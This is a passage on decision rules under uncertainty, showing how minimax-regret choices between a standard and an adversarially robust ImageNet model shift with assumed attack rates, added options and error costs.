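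Anderson and Zachary (2022) object in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that such rules replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary list of scenarios. Raising the upper limit on the share of images attacked from 0.3% to 0.4% would reverse the regret rule's choice between the two ImageNet models. They also warn that people can manipulate regret rules by adding options. Suppose a vendor offers a third model that does 20 points worse than the standard model if there are no attacks and 10 points better if attackers alter 0.3% of images. The standard model's largest regret rises from 5.5 to 10, while the robust model's stays at 8.5. The rule then switches to the robust model, even though nobody wants the third one.

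Testing a range of assumptions avoids relying on a single list. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) recalculates costs for simulated oilfield sensors under 144 combinations of assumptions, with attack rates from 0.5% to 10% and missed-attack costs from 20 to 600. If $p$ and $k$ take those ranges, the robust ImageNet model is the better choice at every value of $k$ when attackers alter more than 0.9% of images. At 0.5%, it is better only if an error under attack does at least 36 times as much harm as an ordinary one, so the developer would need to study the consequences of those errors before choosing.
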